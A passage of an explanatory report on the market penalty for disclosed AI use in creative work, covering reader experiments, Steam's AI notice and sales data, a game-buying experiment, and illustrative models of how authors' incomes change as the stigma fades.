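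Cheong and colleagues then had two language models rate the same article 1,260 times each. Both models also gave it lower ratings when it carried the AI note, by 0.11 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.13 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Without the note, GPT-4o-mini rated Black authors higher than Asian ones, and Qwen rated women higher than men. These advantages largely disappeared with the note, so disclosure lowered ratings more for the favoured groups.

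Machine ratings could affect authors' incomes, since the self-publishing platform Inkitt already uses machine learning to find promising novels. The two models are small and old by current standards, though, and newer ones may not share their preferences. *Everyone prefers human writers, even AI* (Princeton CDH, 2025) reports that Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin also found a bias against supposed AI writing in both people and language models. They asked 556 people and a panel of models which of two texts better captured a particular style, and sometimes swapped the "human" and "AI" labels.

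Fame doesn't seem to protect creators either. Carnevale (2026), in *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they’ve collaborated with AI*, describes two experiments that he ran with Anand Benegal and Lynne Vincent. In the first, participants heard a short piece of video game music, supposedly by either the Oscar-winning composer Hans Zimmer or a first-year music student. Some also learned that the composer had worked "in collaboration with AI technology". This hurt the student's reputation and also Zimmer's, even though participants assumed that Zimmer had relied less on AI.

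If a bestselling novelist and a beginner lose the same share of their readers by disclosing that they used AI, the novelist loses far more money. That may be another reason the authors with the most readers in Reimers and Waldfogel's data were less likely to use AI.

In the second experiment, participants judged an advertising agency employee with a reputation for creativity. The employee's reputation suffered if they said they used AI in creative work, but saying they avoided AI on principle was no better for it than saying nothing. This is discouraging for authors who hope a "Human Authored" mark will win them more sales, though an employee's remark is different from a certificate on a book. Participants may also have assumed that a creative person who says nothing about AI doesn't use it. If readers stop assuming this about novelists, proof of human authorship could become more valuable.

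### When readers and writers think disclosure is necessary

Readers don't want to know about every use of AI, and writers feel differently about which uses count. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave 727 people short descriptions of imaginary reading and writing situations. They asked whether the writer needed to disclose AI use in each one, and varied four aspects of how the writer had used it:

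| What differed | When people saw more need for disclosure |
|---|---|
| Replaceability: could the writer have done the work without AI? | When the writer could not |
| Directness: how much AI text went into the final version? | When a lot did |
| Intentionality: how deliberately did the writer steer the AI? | When the AI took the lead |
| Effort: how hard did the writer work? | No significant difference |

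Readers saw more need for disclosure than writers did. The text's purpose (entertainment, teaching or judging its writer) made no clear overall difference. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, distinguishes between texts by their purpose.

In the results for intentionality, readers saw more need for disclosure when the writer let the AI take the lead, but writers saw less. This is awkward for any system that relies on authors' honesty, because a novelist who accepts whatever plot the chatbot suggests may feel least obliged to disclose it when readers most want to know. The study asked for opinions about imaginary cases, so it can't show how often real authors would stay silent.

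### Effort, quality and the wish for a human author

The penalty could shrink or last for decades, depending on what readers object to. Some may think AI writing takes no effort and deserves less credit. Others may expect it to be bad and look for faults. Both judgements could change as readers learn how particular authors work, or discover that a book they enjoyed was written with AI. But some readers may want a story to come from another person's mind, and better prose would not satisfy them.

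Expectations of poor quality can't easily explain the whole penalty. Raj and colleagues had participants read an article about what AI could do before reading the stories, and the penalty remained. But one article may not change an opinion formed over months of hearing about bad AI books.

The evidence on effort is mixed. Perceived effort accounted for the penalty very well in some of the experiments, yet readers gave no credit to a person who had used AI as a tool and had presumably done some of the work. A better test would tell some readers that a person wrote the story in ten minutes without AI, and others that someone spent a year directing an AI and revising its drafts. If readers mostly care about effort, they should rate the story poorly in the first case, and most of the AI penalty should disappear in the second.

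Two findings suggest that some people want a human author for reasons other than quality. Wu and Holmes (2026) played instrumental music to listeners and found that they were less likely to imagine a story if they believed AI had made the music, even when a person had composed it. The stories they did imagine were less engaging. The belief changed what people did with the music, so the result is harder to dismiss as a grudging score on a questionnaire. Haverals and Martin's paper, *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), cites a similar experiment in which readers found the same metaphors more meaningful, and interpreted them more richly, if they thought a famous poet had written them rather than a computer program.

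Part of the penalty therefore probably reflects a taste for human authorship that better AI won't remove, but nobody has measured how large that part is. Readers' judgments of authenticity don't show its size, because a reader might call a story inauthentic for lacking a human author or for seeming too easy to make. Even a sincere taste can weaken if people grow up reading AI stories.

### Whether the penalty is fading

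Experiments have found the penalty in every year since ChatGPT became popular. In May 2023, Rachel Son and colleagues found that 260 American adults enjoyed identical stories more if they thought a person had written them, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Do people like scripts written by humans or AI better?*. Chu's results appeared in 2024 and Haverals and Martin's in 2025. Sears and Weisberg's appeared in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making* and were widely covered in 2026.

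These researchers still found a penalty when they collected their data, which may have been well before they published. But they used different texts, wording and scales, so comparing the sizes of their effects would show little about how the penalty has changed over time. Raj and colleagues found a penalty throughout their 15 months of experiments, but they also kept changing the texts and switched to a newer version of ChatGPT partway through. They leave open whether the penalty will last, shrink or reverse.

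No one seems to have repeated an experiment over several years with the same texts and wording, though it wouldn't be expensive. Raj and colleagues paid each participant in their first experiment $1.75, so paying another 1,440 people to rate the same six poems would cost about $2,500.

The closest thing to a repeated measurement is a blind test by the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence. He and three other established fantasy writers each wrote a very short story, and visitors to his blog rated their stories and four by ChatGPT. The human writers did slightly better in 2023 but not when he repeated the test in 2025, according to Brandywine Books' *Fiction Throwdown*. This suggests that AI got better at very short fiction, but it can't show whether readers became more tolerant of AI use, because they didn't know which stories were AI-written.

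In Sears and Weisberg's study, participants with more positive views of AI gave higher ratings to stories they believed were AI-written, so the penalty might shrink if the public warms to AI. But people who like AI today may differ in other ways from those who will get used to it later, and people can use AI often without liking it. Raj and colleagues' participants still penalised AI writing, even though they were recruited from an online platform whose members tend to be fairly comfortable with technology.

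### Short texts and no money at stake

Researchers paid most participants in these experiments to read and rate a poem or short story they hadn't chosen. Someone who buys a novel spends several dollars and perhaps ten hours on it. Lawrence (2025) believed that human writers would have won every contest if he could have tested 20,000-word novellas. The large sales of AI novels on Amazon make that doubtful as a general rule, but a reader's feelings about the author could well matter more over a whole book than over one page.

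A 6.2% lower rating could reduce sales by more or less than 6.2%. Suppose a reader is choosing between two crime novels they would rate 5.0 and 4.9. If an AI label takes 0.3 points off the first, the reader buys the second, and the first author loses the whole sale over a small change in opinion. A reader waiting for the next book in a favourite series might buy it despite the label. Someone who objects to AI on moral grounds may never open a labelled novel, however highly they would have rated its prose.

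The experiments could also exaggerate the effect of a label, because they draw attention to the author just before asking for an opinion. Shoppers may overlook a label at the bottom of a product page or forget it by the time they write a review.

*People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works* (Johnson, 2025) describes an experiment with a short story that GPT-4 wrote in the style of the author Jason Brown. Researchers told only some of the participants that AI had written it. People said they preferred human writing, but they were willing to spend as much time and money on the story when they thought it was AI-generated. Authors may therefore lose fewer sales than readers' stated disapproval suggests. But the experiment used only one short story, and purchases of computer games that carry AI labels are better evidence about paying customers.

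## Computer games: AI labels in a shop and in a paid experiment

Game studios hire illustrators for characters and scenery, and writers for stories and dialogue. Many PC players buy games from Steam, an online shop run by Valve. Valve requires developers to tell shoppers about AI-generated material. Steam's customers choose what to look at and spend their own money, unlike the people who rate labelled stories in experiments.

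### Steam's AI notice

Valve introduced the rule in January 2024. Before a game goes on sale, its developer fills in a survey that separates two uses of AI, according to Valve's *Content Survey*. Pre-generated content is anything made with AI during development, such as a painted background. Live-generated content is anything AI produces during play, such as a character's replies. Developers who use live-generated content must also describe their safeguards against illegal output. Valve's staff compare the answers with the game before approving it, and the developer's description of the AI use appears on the store page.

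The original rule covered code as well as art and sound. In January 2026 Valve rewrote its disclosure form to focus on content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", including artwork, sound, story and translations, according to GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*. Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules* reports that AI coding tools don't require a notice. A developer who programs with AI but hires people for the pictures and dialogue can therefore sell a game without a notice, as long as the game contains no AI-made art, sound or text, not even a single texture.

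### Fewer reviews for games with a notice

Game Oracle, a games market analysis company, examined how the notice relates to sales, using a method described in *AI in Games* (Burton, 2025). About 21% of the games released on Steam in 2025 up to November disclosed AI use. Burton left out free-to-play games and November's releases, which hadn't yet been on sale for a full month. The final sample had 9,879 games, of which 17.9% disclosed AI use, according to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*.

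Burton counted reviews because only developers know how many copies they sell. Analysts throughout the industry do the same, since games with more buyers tend to get more reviews. A common rule of thumb is 30 sales per review. Notebookcheck and PC Gamer give the basic comparison:

| | With AI notice | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average reviews in the first month | 4 | 7 |
| Games with no reviews | 19.8% | 15.2% |
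| Median rating, games with at least 100 reviews | 84.6% | 88.3% |

By the rule of thumb, a game with four reviews has sold about 120 copies and one with seven has sold about 210. At $10 a copy, that is $1,200 and $2,100 before Valve takes its 30% cut. The averages of four and seven reviews are presumably medians, because a few hits would push the means far higher.

Games with a notice might get fewer reviews simply because beginners are more likely to use AI, so Burton compared games that were similar in publisher, developer experience and genre. The gap was then about 53%, up from 43% in the basic comparison. According to Tech4Gamers' *AI Use In Games Leads To 40-60% Drop In Sales, Study Reveals*, Burton found no difference among low-quality games, while "good" studios lost 40% to 60%. Low-quality games may show no difference because few people would have bought them anyway.

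### How much of the gap is a disclosure penalty

Two studios can have the same publisher, genre and track record but very different budgets. Suppose one spends $50,000 on art, while the other has $5,000 and uses AI pictures for the rest. The second game may sell worse because it looks worse, with or without an AI notice. On Amazon, most of the gap between AI books and others disappeared once Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, but nobody seems to have compared games by the same studio on Steam.

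Burton estimated that a hidden factor would have to multiply the odds of using AI by 2.7 and also reduce reviews by 22% to explain the gap away. But a yes-or-no weakness of that strength would explain very little. If half of the games without a notice had the weakness, about 73% of the games with a notice would have it, and the games with a notice would get only about 6% fewer reviews as a result. The estimate must therefore refer to something other than the full 53%, or use a different scale. A hidden factor would have to be much stronger to produce the whole gap, but talent and budget could easily be that strong in a market where a few games sell millions of copies and most sell almost none.

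The analysis also assumes that developers are honest about AI. Burton argues that lying to the platform that provides most of their income would be riskier than telling the truth. But 22% of AI games with significant revenue added the notice after release, mostly around the time Valve rewrote the rule in January 2026. Burton collected the data before then, so some successful AI games probably counted as games without AI. This would make the notice look more harmful than it was, especially among good studios.

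The number of reviews may also be a poor measure of sales if AI changes how often buyers write them. Someone who feels cheated by AI art may be more likely to post a complaint, in which case sales fell by more than reviews did. But buyers may not bother to review a cheap game they care little about, and sales would then have fallen by less than reviews.

Even a perfect comparison of this kind would combine the effect of using AI with the effect of admitting it, and only the second would disappear along with the stigma. The 53% is better treated as a sign that the penalty could be large than as a measurement of it. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, which runs a rival shop, is sure that the notice itself does harm. Koselke (2026), in *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*, reports that he called it a "Scarlet Letter of AI" that makes success much harder.

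### Three years of releases

For *Three years of AI on Steam*, the Substack writer fragwyz checked the store pages of all 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026. By the end, about a third of new games had an AI notice. Among games released in the same month, those with a notice were about 55% as likely as the others to reach 100 reviews, or roughly 3,000 sales.

This ratio did not improve in two years, even though AI tools got better. Growing disapproval may have offset the better tools, or easier tools may have attracted less skilled developers. Games also take a long time to make, so many released in 2026 will have used older models. AI games' share of sales rose from 3–6% in 2024 to 10–27% in late 2025 and 2026, mainly because there were more of them.

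Most of these developers were competing for very little money. fragwyz roughly estimates that the top 1% of games took about 94% of all revenue, and that the median game with at least one review earned around $300. If an AI notice halved that $300, the developer would lose about $150, which is too little to count as a living.

Successful and unsuccessful games used AI differently. fragwyz compared the notices of 138 AI games that had at least 1,000 reviews with those of 400 that had fewer than 50:

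| What the notice mentions | Successful games | Unsuccessful games |
|---|---|---|
| AI art, images or textures | 57% | 72% |
| AI voices | 24% | 8% |
| AI translation or localisation | 18% | 6% |
| AI as only an "assistant" or "supplement" | 59% | 41% |
| A person reviewing or refining the AI's work | 21% | 12% |

Players may mind AI voices less than AI pictures, which they see on the store page before they buy. But larger studios are also more likely to need voices and translations, and to have someone to word the notice carefully. So the comparison can't show whether a reassuring sentence wins back any sales.

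More recent figures come from SteamDB, a site that tracks Steam's catalogue, through GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it*. The last column is the difference between the two before it:

| Year | New games | With AI notice | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18,409 | 2,215 (12%) | 16,194 |
| 2025 | 21,170 | 4,677 (22%) | 16,493 |
| 2026, to the start of December | 29,554 | 12,311 (42%) | 17,243 |

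Games with a notice account for about nine-tenths of the growth since 2024, and the number without one has risen slightly. As on Amazon, there is no sign that AI has reduced the number of other works on sale, though their developers may be earning less. It is unclear how many of the games without a notice were made without AI. In November 2026, 2,790 of 5,253 new games had a notice, according to Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026). That leaves 2,463 without one, compared with an average of about 1,400 a month between January and September. Part of this jump may come from games made with AI coding tools, which the notice no longer covers.

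The disclosure penalty has not stopped developers from using AI. For those who could never have paid an artist, releasing a game is better than releasing none, even if the penalty halves its sales.

### Visibility and delays

Of the 11,127 games, demos and expansions released in November, 83% never had more than ten players at once. GamesRadar+ infers that low-effort AI games take little attention or revenue from notable ones.

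They can still make it harder for players to find a little-known studio's game. At Steam Next Fest, developers offer free demos to attract future buyers, and the October 2026 event had more than 7,000. *Valve承認Steam AI垃圾遊戲氾濫但解方還在想 暫不限制開發者上架* (薯泥, 2026) reports that Valve shows players demos at random during the first two days. The more demos there are, the fewer views each one gets, even if its developers worked on the game for years. Valve accepts that this method gives poor games some exposure, but uses it to stop developers from manipulating its recommendations.

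Valve has since cancelled the February 2027 event because the number of submissions was delaying its reviews. It says it would rather improve its recommendations than restrict which tools developers use. *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示* (松本, 2026) reports that some players want a filter that hides AI games. A filter could restore some visibility to studios that avoid AI, but it would also penalize developers more for honestly disclosing AI use on the form.

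### Illustrators and writers whom studios hire

A penalty that reduces studios' earnings can protect the people they hire. Suppose a studio expects to keep $100,000 from a game with human-made art, and an illustrator would charge $15,000. AI could produce equally good pictures for almost nothing, but the game would then need an AI label.

| Sales lost because of the notice | Studio keeps with AI art | Studio keeps with the illustrator |
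|---|---|---|
| 53% | $47,000 | $85,000 |
| 15% | $85,000 | $85,000 |
| 5% | $95,000 | $85,000 |

The studio hires the illustrator only if the notice would reduce sales by more than 15%. If the penalty falls from 53% to 20%, the illustrator's income doesn't change, but if it then falls to 10%, the commission disappears. A gradual change in players' attitudes could therefore cause sudden losses of income for game illustrators and writers.

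A solo developer who expects to keep $2,000 and would pay $1,500 for art chooses AI even if the AI notice cuts that income by 53%, because the $1,060 loss is less than the cost of the art. Stigma therefore gives little protection to illustrators who hope to work for such developers. It most helps those who work for successful studios, where Burton also found the largest gap in reviews.

These calculations assume that the studio is honest and that only sales matter. A studio that expects nobody to recognise its AI art might save the $15,000 and leave the form blank. Another might keep paying an illustrator whose style is part of the game's appeal, even if players no longer object to AI.

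### An experiment with real purchases

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) built a small market where they could control what information buyers saw about the same games, which can't be done with data from Steam. They ran three studies with 1,025 Americans in total and registered their plans before collecting the data.

In the first study, 296 people each designed three computer games. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as a version of Pong, and typed instructions to an AI coding agent, which rewrote the game. They tested the result and gave new instructions, for three rounds in all. For comparison, a language model wrote one paragraph of ideas for improving the same basic game and sent it to the same coding agent. The model could not test or revise the game.

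The participants then became buyers. Each tried out games from another participant's session and stated the most they would pay to play each one for at least a minute instead of the basic version. A computer drew a random price between zero and one dollar. If a buyer's limit was above that price, they paid the price and played the game. Otherwise, they played the basic version for free.

This method measures willingness to pay, because buyers do best by stating the most they would really pay. Suppose a game is worth 40 cents to a buyer. If they state a limit of 60, the price might be set at 50, and they would pay ten cents more than the game is worth to them. If they state 20 and the price is 30, they miss the chance to buy it for ten cents less than it is worth to them. The payments came out of the buyers' own bonuses, and each human designer received the limit the buyer had stated.

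On average, buyers were willing to pay 47 cents for the games designed by AI alone and 37 cents for those designed by people.

For the second study, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 180 creative professionals: 70 graphic designers, 59 content creators and 51 people from the games industry. In the third, 549 new buyers chose among games by the professionals, the amateurs and the AI. The professionals' games got higher quality ratings than the amateurs', but buyers still offered less for the professionals' games than for the AI's. The gap was about half as large as in the first study, relative to how much the offers varied.

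The AI's games were also ahead of people's among the games with the highest offers, although one might expect hundreds of different designers to come up with a few brilliant ideas that a model given the same prompt each time would miss.

Buyers rated the AI's games as more creative, more fun and more polished. The AI may have won partly because it supplied more ideas. Amateurs wrote an average of 60 words of instructions per game, professionals 89 and the AI 235. Both the amateurs and the professionals had expected to win, the professionals by 17 cents, but they changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea.

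People who watched the AI at work then made somewhat better games, though not as good as the AI's. They also took slightly less pride in their games. Still, most participants enjoyed the work, and 71.5% were willing to pay for a personal link to a game they had made. If illustrators and writers feel the same way, many will keep creating when the pay falls.

### What changed when buyers knew the designer

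Conlon and Schwardmann told some buyers whether each game was made by a person working with AI or by AI alone. They didn't tell other buyers which games were which. Across the first and third studies, games made by AI alone led by 6.8 cents among buyers who weren't told and by 6.0 cents among those who were, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The buyers who were given the information had noticed it, since they later recalled it correctly for 92.8% of the games. Those who weren't given it thought the AI's games were just as likely as the others to come from a person. In the third study, some buyers also learned that the human designer would receive the amount they offered, but this made no difference either.

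The result is less precise than the two similar figures suggest. The reported p-value of 0.79 implies a margin of error of about six cents either way on the change in the AI's lead. If a label lowered offers by 6.2%, the average fall in ratings that Raj and colleagues found for creative writing, a 47-cent offer would drop by about three cents, which this experiment could easily have missed. But a 53% penalty would lower the offer by 25 cents, and the results rule out a drop that large for games like these.

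AI also wrote the code for every game in the experiment, and all the buyers knew that AI was involved. The experiment compared AI working with a human designer to AI working alone, so it provides no direct evidence about work that people make without AI. Someone who objects to AI on moral grounds would have had nothing acceptable to buy. Buyers may also have penalised both kinds of game equally, as readers did with AI-assisted and AI-written stories, and the experiment could not have detected that penalty by comparing the two.

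The professionals were also working in an unfamiliar way. A graphic designer could describe a picture to the coding agent but not draw one, and had minutes instead of weeks. The experiment is therefore evidence that people add little value by giving an AI a few short instructions. This should worry illustrators who expect to earn a living that way once the stigma fades, because clients could skip them and have the AI write its own instructions.

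### Why Steam and the experiment may disagree

The two sources may not conflict. If AI games on Steam sell badly because they are worse, the notice could have little effect there too. In the experiment, the games by people also took only a few minutes to make, whereas on Steam a quickly made AI game competes with games that teams have spent years on.

But if the notice does reduce sales on Steam, organised disapproval could be one reason. Players there can read one another's reviews and complaints. The games site Aftermath keeps an "Anti-AI Studio List" and published *Valve Unwilling To Mention Enormous AI-Generated Elephant In Room* (Plunkett, 2026), which criticised Valve's silence about AI. Clemson Open Textbooks' *Artificial Intelligence* reports that organisers withdrew an award from the acclaimed *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* because of AI use. The experiment's buyers, by contrast,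 chose in private, with no campaign to join, and 83% of those in the first study used AI tools themselves.

Even committed players don't always let their disapproval of AI stop them from buying a game. *Crimson Desert* and *Arc Raiders* both carry the AI notice and are among Steam's big successes. Strong demand may let a game succeed despite a notice that would make an unknown game fail.

Shoppers may also treat the notice as a clue to quality. Someone looking at an unfamiliar game on Steam has to guess whether it will be good, and may reasonably take AI art as a sign that the developer cut corners elsewhere. Buyers in the experiment didn't need this clue because they had tried the game before naming a price. As the stigma fades, shoppers with no moral objection to AI would still avoid games with a notice as long as those games were usually worse, and good developers who used AI would keep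 losing sales because of the bad ones.

Buyers also had much less at stake, risking less than a dollar on one minute of play, so they had little reason to care who made the game. Players may care more about who made a story they will follow for 40 hours, as readers may with a novel.

Finally, the buyers knew nothing about the people who designed the games. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that buyers might value human work more when they are familiar with its creator than when they see only a label, and they question how far their findings apply to markets with stars, such as books and music. Most players never learn who painted a game's scenery or wrote its minor characters' lines, so those artists and writers are in much the same position as the experiment's anonymous designers.

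## How authors' incomes change as the penalty falls: a worked model

In real markets, other things change while readers stop minding AI. A small model can isolate the effect of that change in attitude, using numbers made up for illustration rather than estimated.

Readers spend $1,000,000 a year on books. Each book has an appeal, meaning how strongly it attracts readers compared with a typical human-written book, and earns a matching share of the money:

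book's earnings = total spending × (book's appeal ÷ total appeal of all books)

At first there are 1,000 human-written books, each with an appeal of 1 and earnings of $1,000. Newcomers then add 1,000 AI books, each with an appeal of 0.5, which is close to the earnings ratio Chakrabarty and colleagues found in genre fiction. Total appeal rises to 1,500, so a human-written book earns $667 and an AI book $333.

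Now suppose readers know which books are AI-made and value them 40% less. An AI book's appeal drops to 0.3, and a human-written book earns $769. The 40% is arbitrary, but it lies between the 6% drop in ratings in reading experiments and the 53% gap in reviews on Steam. If this penalty disappeared, each human-written book would earn about $100 less.

Economists' models often divide a market among competitors by their relative appeal. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (2025), for example, splits users' traffic between human creators and an AI system according to the quality of what each offers.

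### If anyone can add another AI book

The number of AI books won't stay at 1,000 if they are profitable. Suppose each costs $100 to make and sell, and people keep adding them until a new one earns only that $100. A human-written book with twice the appeal of an AI book earns twice as much, so:

human-written book's earnings = cost of an AI book ÷ appeal of an AI book

| | 40% penalty | No penalty |
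|---|---|---|
| Appeal of an AI book | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Number of AI books | 6,667 | 8,000 |
| Earnings of an AI book | $100 | $100 |
| Earnings of a human-written book | $333 | $200 |

Human authors lose 40% of their income when the 40% penalty disappears, and their percentage loss equals the penalty whatever its size. With a 6% penalty, a human-written book would earn $213, and its author would lose only $13 when the penalty ended. The makers of AI books gain nothing in the long run, because higher sales attract more AI books until each earns $100 again.

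Cheaper AI can lower authors' incomes as much as a smaller penalty can. If the penalty stayed at 40% but the cost of an AI book fell from $100 to $60, a human-written book would also earn $200.

So far the model shows dilution without crowd-out, since all the human authors keep writing. But if half of them need at least $250 a book to continue, they stay while the penalty lasts and leave when it ends. The remaining authors don't benefit from these departures, because another 1,000 AI books replace the 500 lost human-written ones and each remaining human-written book still earns $200.

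When the penalty ends, human authors lose $133,000 in total, which pays for making and selling additional AI books. Mankiw and Whinston (1986) explain in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* that this can be wasteful because a newcomer counts sales taken from existing producers as a gain, although society gains much less. But *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* points out that more variety or lower prices can offset the waste, and readers in this example do have more books to choose from.

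### If authors hide their use of AI

Readers can't penalize a book for AI use they don't know about, and they may not suspect it in a book they enjoy. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that, without labels, people tended to credit the works they liked to human artists, whether or not AI had made them. The study didn't measure purchases.

If every author who uses AI hides it successfully, an AI book keeps its appeal of 0.5 and a human-written book earns $200, even though readers disapprove of AI as much as ever. The income of authors who don't use AI has already fallen by the full amount, so it doesn't fall further when the stigma ends.

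Authors who disclose their use of AI do worst here. A labelled AI book with an appeal of 0.3 would earn only $60 alongside the hidden AI books, less than its $100 cost. If the stigma ended, these authors could return to the market.

The result depends on AI use staying hidden. If one in ten hidden AI books is exposed and loses all its sales, fewer people find them worth making, and a human-written book earns $222.

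Suppose the novelist who secretly uses AI writes better than the typical newcomer, so that each book has an appeal of 0.8. If nearly all other AI authors label their books and suffer the penalty, the novelist's book earns $267. Once the penalty disappears, it earns $160, a 40% loss, just like the human author's. If the other AI authors also hide their use of AI, the book earns $160 both before and after the penalty disappears.

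### The race between established authors

The end of the stigma may also persuade established authors to start using AI. Suppose 1,000 of them each publish two books a year and split $20 million equally, earning $20,000 each. Assume for now that no newcomers enter. With AI, an author can write six books a year, each with an appeal of 0.8, which raises the author's total appeal from 2 to 4.8.

| Authors who use AI | Income with AI | Income without AI |
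|---|---|---|
| Only one | $47,900 | $20,000 |
| 10% | $42,100 | $17,500 |
| 45% | $29,400 | $12,300 |
| 90% | $21,200 | $8,800 |
| All, or all but one | $20,000 | $8,300 |

An author with AI always earns 2.4 times as much as one without it, so each author has a reason to adopt it whatever the others do. But once everyone has adopted it, they all earn $20,000 again and have to pay for the software. They may still be better off if six books take less time to write than two used to. Agricultural economists call a similar process a treadmill. The first farmers to use a new technology profit from it until other farmers' extra output lowers prices.

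In BookBub's survey, 45% of authors used AI, though many used it only for research. If the end of the stigma raised adoption from 45% to 90%, the income of a novelist already using AI in secret would fall 28%, from $29,400 to $21,200. The novelist would gain overall only if the risk of exposure had been costing more than 28% of income on average, as a 30% chance each year of losing the whole year's income would.

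*Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides an audience in the same way but lets some people create more easily than others. In its model, those who find it hardest to create without AI adopt it, while the most efficient creators do not. If the number of creators grows much faster than the audience, nearly everyone adopts AI. The first result fits Reimers and Waldfogel's finding that established authors with more readers were less likely to use AI, though those authors may have avoided it for other reasons.

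Newcomers can change the result of the race. Suppose anyone can publish an AI book with an appeal of 0.5 at a total cost of $3,000, including advertising and their own time. Newcomers enter until each unit of appeal earns $6,000, so an established author earns $28,800 with AI and $12,000 without it. If a few more established authors adopt AI, their extra books replace some of the newcomers' books and nobody else's income changes. This continues until about 48% of established authors have adopted AI and no newcomers are left.

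*Aggregative Oligopoly Games with Entry* (Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin, 2014) proves that this happens in many kinds of market. The proof assumes newcomers on the edge of entering are all alike, and that changes in people's incomes don't affect what they buy. In practice, the weakest newcomers would leave first. Those who remained would be harder to push out, so wider adoption would lower other authors' incomes somewhat.

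### Growing spending, loyal readers and certified books

Fixed spending, readers with no favourite authors and a single market for all books are simplifications. The next table returns to the $1 million market with freely entering AI books and changes one of these assumptions at a time:

| Assumption | Human-written book, 40% penalty | Human-written book, no penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | $333 | $200 | 40% |
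| Spending doubles to $2 million | $333 | $200 | 40% |
| Loyal readers spend $500 on each human author's book | $833 | $700 | 16% |
| Some readers spend $150,000 on certified human books only | $483 | $350 | 28% |

Higher spending by readers doesn't help human authors in the long run if anyone can add AI books. Without the penalty, doubling readers' spending raises the number of AI books from 8,000 to 18,000, and a human-written book still earns $200. If a platform capped AI books at 8,000, a human-written book would earn $400 instead. Higher spending also helps if AI books arrive slowly. In the opening example with 1,000 AI books, a 50% rise in spending would bring each human author's income back to $1,000.

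Loyal readers protect an author because AI books don't compete for their money. In the table, loyal readers provide half of each author's original $1,000. Real authors have very unequal followings, though, and a beginner with no loyal readers would still earn $200. Beginners might struggle to keep writing long enough to gain a following, so fewer authors would have this protection later.

In the example, a separate market for certified human work adds $150 a book when 1,000 certified books share the $150,000. If another 1,000 equally appealing books join, the extra falls to $75. It falls to zero if readers no longer care about having a human author once the general disapproval has faded.

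Authors seem to want such a market. *Human Authored* (Dillon, 2026) reports that the Society of Authors' scheme in the UK had more than 1,400 authors and 2,000 registered books after almost six months. The society hopes to extend it to illustrated works and eventually to non-members. Canada's Writers' Union launched its own certificate in November 2026. These figures don't show whether readers will pay more.

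*What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (The Book (and Bird) Room, 2026) recounts that one of the first questions the Canadian organisers received was how they would check that authors use the label honestly. In the example, an AI book with a false certificate could earn about $75 from readers who want only human work, so cheating has to cost more than $75 on average, through fees, fines or the risk of exposure, to deter it. If cheating costs nothing, AI books flood the certified market too, and a human-written book earns $200 again.

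McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, expect buyers to pay extra for verified human work as AI output becomes abundant. They cite auctions in which people bid less for art they believed involved AI, and even slight involvement lowered bids disproportionately. A certificate that allowed some AI use might therefore lose much of its value. They also warn that this market may support few people, because much of the demand would come from rich buyers. They suggest making certificates portable between platforms, so that a platform can't keep the premium for itself.

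### When should platforms require disclosure?

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models creators who can hide their use of AI. Each creator makes one work, with or without AI. AI lowers the cost and may make the work better or worse. Viewers value a work less if it carries an AI label, by an amount that varies from creator to creator. The platform's AI detector makes mistakes, but a creator caught hiding AI loses some of viewers' trust and may pay a fine.

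Suppose a creator is choosing between making a work by hand and making it with AI. The human-made work brings in $1,000 and costs $500 to make, which leaves the creator $200 after the platform's 30% commission. The AI work is equally good and costs $250. The detector is right 60% of the time, and getting caught reduces the value of a labelled work by a further 20%. There is no fine yet.

| Share of the value that viewers still see in labelled AI work | Profit without AI | Profit hiding AI | Profit disclosing AI |
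|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $200 | $131 | −$40 |
| 60% | $200 | $232 | $170 |
| 90% | $200 | $332 | $380 |

Creators whose viewers strongly dislike AI avoid it, and those whose viewers hardly mind disclose it. Creators in between hide it.

Wu and colleagues compare a rule requiring creators to disclose their use of AI with a system in which the platform only labels the AI content it detects. In the worked case, the fine that maximizes the platform's profit is just high enough to stop creators from hiding their use of AI. With that fine, their formulas imply that the share of creators using AI falls from 60% to 36%, the platform's commission rises by about 5% and creators' total profit falls by about 11%.

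More generally, they find that requiring disclosure benefits the platform only when AI's quality and cost savings are both moderate. As AI gets better, the best fine shrinks and eventually reaches zero. Requiring disclosure always makes AI use more visible and lowers creators' total profit. It raises the average quality of works only if AI's works are worse than people's.

The end of the stigma looks far better for creators in this model than in the appeal model. If viewers stopped discounting labelled AI work, every creator in the worked case would use AI openly and make $450, compared with an average of $245 under the disclosure rule. Nobody would lose, because the model assumes that a creator's revenue doesn't depend on how many others publish. That assumption might be roughly true if better videos made people watch more, but it is a poor description of Kindle Unlimited, where authors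 share a fund, or of any other finite market.

If the detector were right 99% of the time, the creator in the middle row would make only $90 by hiding AI use, less than by disclosing it. Pangram's reported error rates are below 1%. But a good detector encourages honesty only if someone uses it and tells the audience, and Amazon doesn't tell readers.

Researchers could test the prediction that hidden AI use is most common among creators whose audiences mind it moderately by measuring readers' attitudes in each genre and running a detector on unlabelled works. They could also check whether AI use falls when a platform starts requiring public labels, compared with a similar platform that doesn't.

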